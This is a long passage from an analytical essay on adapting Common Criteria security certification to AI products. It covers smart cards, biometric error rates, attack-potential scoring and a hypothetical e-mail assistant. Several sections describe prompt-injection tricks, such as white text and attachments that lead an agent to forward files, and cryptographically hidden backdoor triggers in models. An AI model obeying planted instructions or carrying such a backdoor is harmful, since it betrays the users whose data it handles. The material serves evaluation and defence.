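Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, had issued about 750,000 of the affected identity cards. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian authorities heard of it only at the end of August. In early November they suspended the cards' certificates until holders installed an update, which switched the cards to another kind of cryptography that the chip supported. Computer makers released new firmware for their laptops, and the token maker Yubico offered free replacements.

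Composition rules could not have caught this flaw, because the card software called the library correctly and the library returned keys that worked. The card's evaluators had no duty to repeat the chip's functional tests, so they had little reason to examine how the library chose its primes. The non-interference method would probably have passed the cards too, because no part undermined another's policy. All these methods check for faults where parts meet and rely on the earlier evaluations for everything inside each part.

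The earlier evaluators had much better access to the product than anyone is likely to have to a commercial language model's development, because EAL5 requires source code. Infineon said that the German certification body had certified the function and that the process had revealed no mathematical weakness. The attack was new in 2017, but a reviewer with the formula could have calculated the loss of randomness years earlier.

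The researchers, by contrast, found the flaw without seeing the code. For a study published in 2016, the Masaryk group generated more than 60 million keys with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, and the keys from Infineon's chips stood out. The group later deduced the formula from such keys. Black-box testing succeeded because the fault showed in every key and the testers could generate as many keys as they wanted. It would have been much less likely to reveal a fault that appeared only on rare inputs.

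### What the sec-certs studies measured

After a flaw like ROCA, owners of certified products need to know which products contain the faulty part. This is hard to find out from the published certificates, because they refer to each other in no consistent format. Researchers at Masaryk University, including some who had worked on ROCA, built a tool called sec-certs that extracts the information automatically.

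Their first study, released in 2023, matched certified products with vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database. Some assurance requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The graded levels are packages of such requirements, so this result supports them more than Lipner's recollection does that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others.

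But the association may have other causes. Many products at high levels are smart cards and chips with a narrow purpose, while firewalls and operating systems contain far more code and usually have lower levels. The database also lists only flaws that somebody has found and reported, and fewer people can examine a security chip than a common operating system. ROCA would have been missing from the database for at least five years.

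In the second study, from 2024, researchers traced the references among 5,394 certificates and trained a classifier to separate real dependencies from other mentions, such as a reference to an earlier version of the same product. They found that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on just a dozen components. Some certificates also referred to products whose certificates were already archived. If certifiers accepted composition for AI products, many of those products could similarly come to depend on a few popular language models.

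### What a model supplier would have to hand over

The supplier of the e-mail assistant's model would first need a certificate that covers the property the assistant relies on. A certificate for the supplier's data centre would not help, because the upper layer may rely only on functions that evaluators examined in the lower one. The supplier would have to claim, for example, that the model does not follow instructions in text marked as untrusted, and state the strength of attacker the claim covers.

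The report for the assistant's evaluators would have to identify the exact model, perhaps by a checksum of its weights. It would also list the settings that the first laboratory used, including any filters and the method for marking untrusted text, and explain how to check these settings. Its section on development sites would cover where the supplier trained the model and stored its weights.

The most useful part would be the record of attacks, which should list the kinds of hidden instruction the first laboratory tried, how often each succeeded, and examples that still work. The assistant's evaluators could then test whether the developer's own safeguards stop those attacks. A supplier would hesitate to release the examples, because the same message might work against every product built on the model. The smart-card rules offer a solution, since they keep the report from the product's developer,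 who would receive only guidance. For instance, the guidance might say that a model which reads strangers' e-mail should not send files without a person's approval.

Card evaluators can also request "open samples", chips on which they may load their own test software. Under Common Criteria, these samples are meant to help evaluators separate the chip's vulnerabilities from the application's. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be access to the model with the supplier's protections but without the assistant's, so that evaluators could write their own instructions and connect their own tools.

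In return, the supplier could withhold its training data and most details of the model's design from the assistant's developer, as a chip maker can with its detailed design. That may be the main reason a commercial supplier would want composition.

The method would still fit poorly in some respects. It assumes that the upper layer does not modify the lower one, but a developer who trains the model further on the office's correspondence modifies it. It also assumes that the lower layer does not use the upper layer's functions, but an assistant's model calls the developer's tools. If certifiers treated these calls merely as output that the developer's software interprets, an unmodified model on the office's own computers might count as a lower layer. A model that the assistant reaches over a network would belong to the networked type, for which the Common Criteria have no method.

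Eighteen months would also be a long time for a report on a language model. Suppliers often replace their models sooner, and an attacker can try a new wording with far less effort than a new attack on a chip. Certification bodies may set a shorter period, but the supplier would then have to cooperate in frequent reassessments.

Composition would not raise the assistant's level either, because the lower layer must have at least as high a level as the whole, and a model evaluated on its own would also be limited to EAL1 or perhaps EAL2. However, the assistant's evaluators would start with a list of attacks that had already worked on the model, which they would not have in an ordinary EAL1 evaluation.

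## Face and fingerprint recognition: certifying a learned component by its error rates

Certifiers already have experience with trained models in face and fingerprint recognition. Many phones unlock when their owner looks at the camera or touches a sensor, and the software that recognizes the face or fingerprint is often a neural network. Its developer can't explain the weights any more than the supplier of the e-mail assistant's model could. The Common Criteria still allow this component inside the target of evaluation, and evaluators judge it mainly by how often it makes mistakes.

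The rules come from the Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), whose members include companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics. Version 1.1 of its *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022) adds requirements for biometric unlocking to a protection profile for mobile devices. According to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security*, version 2.0 followed in March 2025 to match the 2022 edition of the standard.

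Some products certified this way, such as the iPhone, rely on neural networks for a security function. Apple (2025) claims conformance to the module in its security target for iOS 18, which covers phones with chips from the A13 to the A18 Pro. The *Validation Report for Apple iOS 18* (2025) from NIAP, which runs the American scheme, names atsec as the testing laboratory. Most of these phones have Face ID, which matches faces with neural networks, according to Apple's public security guide. Apple trained another network to resist photographs and masks.

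### What the developer describes and the evaluator checks

The developer can keep the public description brief. It can state that the phone detects fakes without explaining how, because details would help attackers. A confidential document should give the evaluator a thorough understanding of the biometric functions and their performance. BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021), the supporting document for evaluators, specifies much of the content of this confidential document. The developer explains how the phone judges the quality of an image, how it creates and updates the stored template of the owner's face or finger, and how it protects this data. The supporting document requires nothing about training data or weights. The developer has to report only one property of the comparison algorithm itself, which is whether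 swapping the two images changes the result.

Evaluators test the software around the algorithm more closely. They try to enrol a face or finger without first entering the passcode. They present poor samples, such as a cold finger or one held at the wrong angle, and use a special test version of the phone to read its internal quality scores. They also scan the main memory during an unlock to confirm that it contains no unencrypted biometric data. A developer may propose source-code analysis instead of the scan, but that would only show where the data goes, not how the network recognises a face.

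Evaluators must rely solely on the developer's own test report for recognition accuracy. They check that the developer followed a repeatable procedure, logged every attempt and explained any discarded samples, but they do not repeat the test. BIO-iTC justifies this on the grounds that the function has limited use, since the phone allows only a few failed attempts and, under the module's assumptions, nobody uses the biometric check for sensitive services such as payments.

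The module adds no assurance requirements to those of the mobile profile. It uses the same requirements for independent testing and vulnerability analysis as EAL1, the level that seemed safest for the e-mail assistant.

### Which errors count

At each attempt, the phone calculates how similar the new sample is to the stored template and accepts it if the score exceeds a threshold. Version 1.1 of the module sets limits for three kinds of error:

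- The false match rate is the proportion of attempts by other people, using their own faces or fingers, that the phone wrongly accepts. It may not exceed 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.
- The false non-match rate is the proportion of the owner's attempts that the phone wrongly rejects. It may not exceed 5%.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the proportion of attempts with one type of fake that the phone accepts. It may not exceed 15%, but this limit applies only if the developer claims to detect fakes, which is optional.

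The first two limits are both needed because a developer can lower either rate by moving the threshold, which raises the other. For example, a phone that rejected everyone would have a false match rate of zero. The *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* (2021), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), warns that impressive error rates can mislead for this reason.

Developers may instead claim a false accept rate and a false reject rate, which are measured over whole transactions. If a phone allows five tries before it requires the passcode, a transaction consists of up to five tries. A false match rate of 0.01% per try could mean a 0.05% chance that a stranger gets in. A rate of 0.01% is therefore a stronger claim per transaction than per try.

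### How many trials a claim needs

A test without a single false match does not show that the rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the developer runs n independent trials. The probability of seeing no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Any higher rate would produce an error-free test less than one time in twenty. Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

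p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of 3. Claiming an error rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 error-free trials. One false match would raise the number to about 47,000. The module also allows 80% confidence, which requires about 16,000 error-free trials because ln 0.2 ≈ −1.6 replaces ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

BIO-iTC lets developers reach 30,000 transactions without recruiting 30,000 people, because they can compare each person's samples with everyone else's templates. With 174 people, this gives 174 × 173 = 30,102 transactions. If the developer claims a false match rate and collects five samples from each person, 78 people are enough, because 78 × 77 × 5 = 30,030.

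The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but these are not. Some people have templates that others match unusually easily. One such person in a group of 174 affects 173 comparisons with that template, and a group that happens to include none will look better than the population. Five images of the same finger also largely repeat the same evidence. A tester who used each person only once could form just 87 pairs from 174 people, and 87 error-free trials support an error-rate limit of about 3.4%. The limit that the evidence actually supports is somewhere between 3.4% and 0.01%, because comparing one person with many others does add information. BIO-iTC considers the statistical loss acceptable, but it does exclude the most obvious repetition. If the algorithm treats both images alike, comparing Anna with Ben and Ben with Anna counts once, so the developer needs 246 people for 30,000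 transactions.

The result also applies only to people like those in the test. Developers must report their volunteers' age, sex and ethnic background and how they recruited them, but the volunteers may be the developers' own employees. A group of this size will seldom include identical twins, and Apple warns that false matches with Face ID are more likely among twins, siblings who look alike, and young children.

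### Testing with fakes

People cannot choose their own faces, so testing a phone on a random sample of people can estimate how often it would accept a stranger. Such a test reveals little about attacks with fakes, because the attacker can choose the material and method. Standards call the use of a fake a presentation attack. BIO-iTC acknowledges that nobody can list all possible fakes, and that two laboratories might reach different verdicts on the same phone if each invented its own. It therefore maintains a toolbox of recipes for faking faces, fingerprints, eyes and veins, based on published research and its members' experience.

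BIO-iTC's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) describes the test. The laboratory recruits three people, who enrol by following the phone's instructions and complete at least five trial enrolments to check that it recognises them. For each recipe, evaluators make three fakes of each person, nine in all. A fake might be a photograph of a face, a fingerprint moulded in glue, or a print of a vein pattern photographed with an infrared camera. Evaluators must use every recipe that applies to the phone's sensor. If they reuse old fakes, they must mix them with new ones, because glue dries and a fingerprint copied in winter may no longer match in summer.

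Evaluators present each fake ten times. The phone passes if it accepts the fake once or not at all. If it accepts the fake twice, they try ten more times, and the phone fails if it accepts the fake again, since three out of twenty is 15%. The phone must pass with all nine fakes.

Ten tries with a single fake give only a rough estimate of how often it works. If a fake works 30% of the time, the phone still has about a one-in-six chance of passing with it. Results from all nine fakes together are much more informative. If each worked 15% of the time, the phone would have only about a 1% chance of passing with all of them, assuming independent tries.

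But the 15% limit is lenient. If a fake works on 15% of single tries and the phone allows five, an attacker has about a 56% chance of getting in. A developer who claims error rates for whole transactions has to meet the 15% limit for transactions too, which is much stricter.

If the phone passes, evaluators begin penetration testing. They take the fakes that came closest to success and try to improve them, for example with different paper, a clearer image or more practice in holding the fake at the right distance. They may try as often as they like, but both rounds of testing should fit into a single week. They also search for kinds of fake published since the toolbox came out, but they must report any new kind to BIO-iTC and can use it only once a new version of the toolbox includes it. The tests cover only attackers with basic attack potential, so a pass is little evidence that the phone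 would resist a skilled forger.

The *Regula PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025), from the American laboratory iBeta, reports that Regula's face-checking software, running on an iPhone 15 Pro, accepted none of 750 fakes. iBeta tested the software against the biometric standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, not under Common Criteria. By the rule of 3, the upper limit on the rate of accepted fakes is 3/750, or 0.4%. But iBeta used five types of fake with 150 attacks each, so the limit for any one type is 3/150, or 2%. The limit for each type matters because an attacker will use whichever works best. The test gives no limit for types it did not include.

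### The German profile and ISO/IEC 19989

The German profile requires more design documents than the mobile module but less attack testing. BSI started from EAL2, including its security architecture and basic design, then removed the vulnerability analysis. BSI assumes an attacker who tries only the obvious fakes that evaluators also try. It describes the result as a purely functional evaluation, suitable where assurance about the basic functions is enough. It also added a requirement for fixing flaws, because it expects people to find flaws in biometric systems later.

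The profile leaves the maximum error rates to each security target. For detecting fakes, BSI chose not to follow the full statistical method of ISO/IEC 30107-3 because it considers such metrics unsuitable for this kind of security certification. A product can also claim biometric recognition without detecting fakes, but its security target must then include the assumption that the surroundings prevent such attacks, perhaps because a guard watches the sensor. That assumption is more plausible at a staffed entrance than for a stolen phone.

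The German profile is a useful precedent for the e-mail assistant. It shows that a certification body can accept an EAL2 design description for a product with a learned part, if the developer divides the product into subsystems such as capturing, comparing and deciding. But the profile leaves out the attack analysis that EAL2 normally requires, which is the most important analysis for the assistant.

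ISO/IEC 19989 comes closest to combining error rates with a real search for weaknesses. Its third part, on fakes (ISO/IEC, 2020), separates functional tests from penetration testing. Functional tests measure error rates for each kind of fake, and the worst rate is the main indicator of quality. These tests can reveal vulnerabilities but cannot rule them out, and they give no information about untested kinds of fake. Evaluators therefore have to create new fakes for penetration testing, which depends on their skill and uses no statistics. They continue until their confidence matches the level of vulnerability analysis that the developer claims. The mobile module uses approved recipes and a one-week limit, so its search is less thorough, but laboratories can reproduce the results.

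BIO-iTC has since proposed more demanding tests. Its *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026) would allow vulnerability analysis of fake detection at the depths used in EAL2 and EAL4, with justifications limited to that function. This proposal relies on the multi-assurance method of the 2022 Common Criteria. The draft *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) also ties the requirements on fakes to selections in the security target, which should make it clearer whether a developer claims them. If certification bodies accept this approach, they would have a precedent for attacking one learned function harder than the rest of a product, and the developer of the e-mail assistant could ask for similar treatment.

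### When an error rate can replace knowledge of the internals

The biometric module gives a workable answer to Patel's question of what a security requirement should state, but only for one classifier and under conditions that phone unlocking happens to meet.

Face recognition has only two possible answers, and testers know which is correct because they know whose face is in front of the camera. Casual impostors use their own faces, so a sample of volunteers can represent them. Deliberate attackers have to make a physical object, and the known methods are few enough for testers to collect. The phone also asks for the passcode after a few failed attempts, which makes an error rate tolerable on a phone even if it would be too high for a bank vault.

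The e-mail assistant meets some of these conditions for some claims. Evaluators can tell whether it forwarded a file to an outside address as easily as they can tell whether a phone unlocked. They could feed it 30,000 ordinary messages from many senders and, if it never forwarded anything wrongly, put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such accidents. An office that receives 1,000 messages a day might still see one every ten days. Misleading summaries are harder to count, because two competent officials may disagree about what a summary should have included.

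The larger difference is that a sender can write any text, try thousands of versions against their own copy of the model or a similar one, and send only the version that works. The sender's chance of success may then be close to 100%, whatever the error rate on ordinary mail. Random trials would also miss a trigger that someone had planted in the model, as they would in face recognition. The assistant also may not lock after a few failures. The developer could add such a limit, but senders can easily change their addresses.

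A toolbox of known tricks would still be useful. Evaluators could hide instructions in white text, attachments or quoted replies, repeat each trick in many wordings, and report a success rate for each kind of trick, as ISO/IEC requires for fakes. A small change of wording can change a model's response, so success with one wording would be weaker evidence about the next than success with one glue fingerprint is about another. The security target could nevertheless state a maximum error rate for ordinary mail and another for each listed trick. The office could not infer from either figure how likely a sender with a new trick is to succeed.

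## Scoring attacks on deep learning: the ISO/IEC 25959 project

The biometric tests cover only attackers with basic attack potential. That rating comes from a points table for all kinds of IT products, and evaluators find it hard to apply the table to a trained model. The ISO/IEC 25959 project aims to adapt it to deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks.

### How evaluators score an attack

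Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO publishes as ISO/IEC 18045. They score each attack on five factors and add up the points. A higher total means the attack is harder to carry out.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; 19 for anything longer |
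| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted (available under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (known only to certain teams at the developer) 7; critical (known only to a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy (less than a day, fewer than 10 samples) 1; moderate (less than a month, fewer than 100 samples) 4; difficult (at least a month or 100 samples) 10 |
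| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill with the technology and with ways to attack it, while knowledge of the target means knowledge of the specific product. If an attacker could never get enough access, perhaps because guards patrol the site, evaluators treat the attack as infeasible regardless of its score on the other factors. The factors can partly replace each other, since an expert or a better machine saves time, so evaluators use the lowest-scoring combination that works.

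| Total | Attack potential required | Levels at which the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 and above |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL5 and above |
| 20–24 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A single successful attack can fail a product. If evaluators break a product with an attack worth 21 points, for example, the product fails at EAL6 but can still pass at EAL5. If it passes, the weakness stays in the certified product as a "residual vulnerability".

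The totals are rough. In the methodology's own example, users log in with a code of four to six different digits. There are 5,026 possible four-digit codes, and the terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs 42 hours on average to guess one. The methodology gives this attack 1 point and leaves it unrated because it is too easy even for Basic. Under the published tables, it should score 2, one for the time and one for easy access, and any total below 10 counts as Basic. The product fails either way, but a one-point error could change the result for an attack close to a threshold. The methodology states that nobody has proved the values mathematically and that some technologies may need different ones. ISO published a new edition in May 2026, in which the annex on vulnerability assessment is binding instead of guidance.

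Smart-card evaluators already have their own table for scoring attacks. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) explains that these evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, whereas the general methodology combines the two. A card counts as resistant to attackers with high attack potential only if every successful attack scores at least 31, compared with 25 in the general table.

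### The project and its reasons

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group on security evaluation, began studying AI products in April 2024, according to its *Liaison Statement* (2026). Eight national standards bodies supported a project on attack potential, which ISO started on 18 September 2025. The project's editors come from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

The text was still a working draft in March 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked experts for more attack scenarios by May and the editors for a new draft by June, with comments due at the end of July, in its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026). The editors were still developing scenarios on 1 October, according to the summary of a conference talk, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). Working drafts go to the group's experts, not the public, and several rounds of comments and ballots normally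 follow. Laboratories will therefore have to rely on the general table for some time.

A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, will add notes on AI to the assurance requirements of the Common Criteria and consider new functional requirements for AI, according to ISO. It is more likely than ISO/IEC 25959 to settle what a security requirement for a classifier should specify.

The reasons for ISO/IEC 25959 appear in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, which the British Standards Institution (not the German office with the same initials) published for comment. The proposed scope is image recognition, mainly for face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, though others may use the table elsewhere. The proposal makes two complaints about the general table:

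- It contains nothing specific to attacks on deep learning, so evaluators cannot apply it to such products without changes or further guidance.
- Its four ratings do not match the three assurance levels in some regulations, such as "basic", "substantial" and "high" in EU law.

The practical problem is the amount of research evaluators would find when they search public sources, which even EAL1 requires. The proposers used Google Scholar to count papers from 2022 to 2024 by words in their titles. They found about 2,750 with "adversarial attacks", meaning inputs made to fool a model, but only 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic programming flaw. They also found 613 with "poisoning attacks" and 568 with "deep learning privacy".

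These counts show how much an evaluator might have to read. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 3,900 papers on deep learning would take one person about six months, while a low-level evaluation should take only a few months in total. The counts do not show that deep learning has fifty times as many weaknesses, because buffer overflows are an old subject and people usually report new ones in vulnerability databases instead of academic papers.

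The proposers want evaluators to skip any paper whose attack needs more attack potential than the product has to resist. But someone must read a paper to score its attack, so skipping papers saves effort only if the scoring work is shared. The proposers suggest that researchers state the value of each factor in their own papers.

### Factors in the terms of deep learning

The new table would keep the five factors but describe them in terms from deep-learning papers. The proposal's examples are whether the attack is black-box or white-box, how much graphics processor (GPU) time it needs, the minimum number of queries to the model, and how hard the attack is to notice. The proposal does not assign each example to a factor, but most fit one fairly naturally.

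The distinction between black-box and white-box attacks belongs under knowledge of the target, because a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker also knows the model's internals. Queries belong under window of opportunity if the attacker must send them to the victim's product, because each one risks detection. Queries to the attacker's own copy of the model carry no such risk and take only time. Visibility also belongs under window of opportunity, since a shop assistant may remove a conspicuous sticker.

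Computing time is harder to score. An attack that needs 1,000 GPU-hours takes about six weeks on one processor, which scores 7 points for elapsed time. On 100 rented processors, it takes ten hours and scores no points for time. The methodology counts hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, so the rented processors would probably add 4 points. Evaluators would use the lower score and give the attack 4 points. A new table could instead state a value for 1,000 GPU-hours.

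An earlier attempt to measure attackers' effort shows why any such table involves arbitrary choices. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning models, describes an attack that altered half the training images of a network that recognises German road signs, cutting its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 1,037 seconds, about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and 21 steps, and the researchers found no consistent way to combine these figures into one value for effort. A points table can combine them only because a committee has decided how many points a month or an expert is worth. The attack would score nothing for time or equipment, since it took 17 minutes on a home computer. The framework did not measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get access to half of another company's training data, which would be the main difficulty.

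### What evaluators would test at each level of risk

The proposal describes three products to show how the table would guide evaluators.

Evaluations of low-risk products, such as image recognition for personal use with no security purpose, would concentrate on black-box attacks by people who know little about the product or about deep learning. They would skip attacks that require the attacker to train a model, although these are common in research papers.

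An automated checkout that recognises drinks and other goods is the example of significant risk. A customer might attach an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead the model, so that the checkout misses an item or mistakes it for a cheaper one. Evaluators would look for attacks that researchers have demonstrated with physical objects. They would spend little time on attacks that alter a digital image, because a customer cannot normally access the image inside the machine.

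Object recognition for autonomous driving is the high-risk example. Evaluators would assume the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's architecture and the details of its defences. They would also try to make promising digital attacks work on physical objects from different angles and in different light.

Skipping an attack because it requires training a model is reasonable only while every attacker has to do the training. Once someone publishes a working adversarial patch, a layman can print it. According to the methodology's general description of this effect, people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that need little expertise.

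### A worked score for the checkout

Suppose a checkout's security target states that the machine charges the correct price for each item, and evaluators find that a printed patch makes it mistake whisky for lemonade. The scores below use the general table, with times and skills assumed to illustrate the method.

In the first case, the checkout uses an open-weight model, and the attacker knows which one. The attacker develops the patch on a private copy and tries it on a few short visits to the shop. In the second case, the weights are secret, and the attacker first has to obtain them from the vendor. The other four factors stay the same, which isolates the effect of secrecy. In the third case, the weights are also secret, but the attacker develops the patch on a similar public model and corrects it over more visits.

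| Factor | Open weights | Secret weights, obtained from the vendor | Secret weights, similar public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | One month: 4 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
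| Total | 8, Basic | 15, Moderate | 14, Moderate |

With open weights, the checkout fails at every level. When the weights are secret and the attacker has to obtain them, the same patch on the same model scores 15, so the attack no longer prevents certification at EAL4. If the vendor shared the weights with shops under a non-disclosure agreement, knowledge of them would be rated restricted instead of sensitive, and the total would be 11, which is Enhanced-Basic.

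Evaluators have to use the lowest-scoring attack that works, so before settling on 15 they must consider an attack developed on a similar public model. Under these assumptions that attack scores 14, which gives the same rating. But if a patch developed on the public model worked on the secret one without correction, the attacker would need no more time or visits than with open weights, and the total would drop back to 8. A laboratory can test whether patches transfer this way by developing them on public models and trying them on the checkout.

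The scores also depend on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who thought the open-weight attack needed an expert would give it 11 points, and the checkout could pass at EAL2. The table has no factor for how often the patch works, although the methodology lets evaluators adjust a rating if an attack depends on an unlikely chance event. Stealing one bottle scores the same as stealing a thousand, because the size of the loss does not count.

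### Whether secrecy should improve a grade

Secrecy makes some attacks harder, and the methodology gives up to 11 points for it on any product. A score that ignored it would overstate the danger from attackers who cannot get the weights. The checkout's vendor could reasonably object to a verdict that assumed the weights had been stolen when they had not.

But if someone leaks the weights, every checkout with that model drops from 15 points to 8 at once. No update can make the weights secret again, so the vendor would have to replace the model. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key, partly because a key is easy to change.

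Secrecy is a particularly weak basis for a grade when the vendor bought the model. The supplier and perhaps many other customers hold the secret, and the checkout's vendor may not know how well they protect it. The vendor could still gain 7 points because the supplier discloses nothing, even though this also keeps evaluators from examining the model. A competitor that used an open-weight model would not get those points, although its evaluators could run more tests and outside researchers could report weaknesses.

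The proposal's examples suggest a partial solution. At the highest risk, evaluators assume an attacker with full knowledge, so secrecy earns no points. At lower risk, certifiers could give points for secrecy only if the laboratory has examined how the supplier and the vendor protect the weights, including the copy in each checkout. They could also publish the score both with and without those points. A buyer who saw "15, or 8 if the weights leak" would know how much the grade depends on keeping the weights secret.

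### Language models and agents

The October 2026 talk also covered language models and agents, which are AI systems that take actions through other software. ICCC gives no point values for them, but the e-mail assistant is a test of the general table.

If the assistant has no defences, a layman could write a working hidden instruction in a day. The attack needs no secret knowledge or special equipment, and anyone can send the office a message, so it scores 0. If the developer adds good filters that only an expert could get past, after two weeks of work, the attack scores 6 for expertise and 2 for time. Even with another point for access, the total is 9, which is still Basic. The filters would make the office much safer, but the assistant would fail at every level with or without them.

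Attacks in text score low mainly because they need little equipment or access, which account for most of the points given to attacks on hardware. A table for language models would need finer ratings below 10 or additional factors. One possible factor is the number of messages an attacker must send to the office before one succeeds. Attempts on the attacker's own copy of a model should count only as time, because the office never sees them.

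Visibility also matters less for attacks on the assistant. A cashier may notice a strange sticker, but the assistant reads each message before any official does, so a planted instruction may succeed even if it is in plain sight. Visibility matters again if an official must approve the assistant's actions.

With agents, evaluators must also decide what counts as a successful attack. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant write a false summary may be much easier to produce than one that makes it open a file, copy the contents and send them out without approval. Each result needs its own score, and the security target must state which results would violate its claims. The editors may later try out their scoring on a model product, and could then have several laboratories score the same attacks to see how much the scores depend on the evaluator.

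### Attackers who use AI

The ICCC summary presents agents as targets of attack, not as tools for attackers. Agents could change the scores more as tools than as targets, because they affect the two factors that contribute most to the score of an attack using public information and ordinary equipment.

Publicly available agents can write, run and correct programs. Suppose such an agent lets a layman develop the checkout patch in a quarter of the time. The attack then scores no points for expertise, and a month's work takes a week. The open-weight attack falls from 8 points to 2, the attack with weights obtained from the vendor from 15 to 9, and the attack developed on a similar public model from 14 to 6. All three are now Basic, so the checkout fails at every level, whether or not the weights are secret. Secrecy accounts for 7 of the 9 points that remain in the second attack. AI assistance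 would therefore make grades depend more on secrets and physical access, which an agent does not provide by itself.

These reductions are assumptions too. A laboratory could measure them by giving the same task to people of different skill, with and without an agent.

The methodology does not specify how to count an AI system that the attacker uses. A service that anyone can subscribe to would be standard equipment and add no points. If ordinary services refused to help and the attacker had to adapt another model, evaluators might classify the adapted model as specialised equipment and add 4 points. The three totals would then be 6, 13 and 10, and the two attacks on secret weights would be Enhanced-Basic. The 4 points would no longer apply once someone released a model that helped without adaptation, even though the checkout had not changed.

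Scores for difficult attacks would go out of date fastest. A new tool that halves the time for an attack lowers the score by 1 point if the attack took two weeks, but by 6 points if it took four months. The whole Moderate range covers 6 points, so a single new tool might lower such a score by a full rating, and the 18-month limit on smart-card reports could be too long for it.

Laboratories would not have to repeat the whole evaluation each time better tools appear. They already know the residual vulnerabilities in a certified product and could recalculate their scores. This would be easier if each report gave the date of the score and the tools the evaluators assumed.

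The same problem affects the plan to filter papers by score. A researcher in 2024 may have rated an attack as needing several months of an expert's work, and a laboratory that later relied on that rating could skip an attack that had since become easy. Researchers could instead report the hours of skilled work, the GPU-hours and the number of queries separately, much as *RMF* does with its measures, and let each laboratory convert them into points when it does an evaluation.

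## Backdoor experiments: what testing from outside can miss

Evaluators can test models only against attacks they know about. Someone with influence over a model's training can plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The e-mail assistant's model might handle every message correctly until one arrives with a particular phrase, and then ask to forward the day's correspondence. Certifiers who accept the model on its tested behaviour alone are relying on the tests to include that phrase.

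### Backdoors that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But a dishonest company could deliver a model that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, and then sell applicants instructions for making that change.

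Their first theorem applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is unproven, but modern cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

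The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. If one input in 2^128 were a valid trigger, a billion billion random tests would have a chance of about 3 in 10^21 of including one. The theorem also rules out finding a new trigger through a cleverer search or from a collection of old ones. An error-free test still puts an upper bound on the error rate for random inputs, as it does for face recognition, but an attacker with the key does not choose inputs at random.

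This backdoor is hidden from anyone who can only query the model, but an expert with the model's full description might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. The expert would then know that the model had a backdoor but still could not produce a trigger.

Their second group of results covers a buyer who has the weights and the training data. For two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, they proved that no efficient program can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. The first proof relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the second on the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

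In these proofs the malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A certifier who checked the data and the training code would find nothing wrong. The supplier could prove mathematically that it had run the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers. Such a proof would help only a customer who had specified the whole training procedure, and most customers buy a model because they can't specify one.

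Neither network resembles a large language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other training methods allow equally well-hidden backdoors. But they proved that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. This counts against the common hope that a buyer can remove a backdoor by training the model a little further.

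### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The defence builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs.

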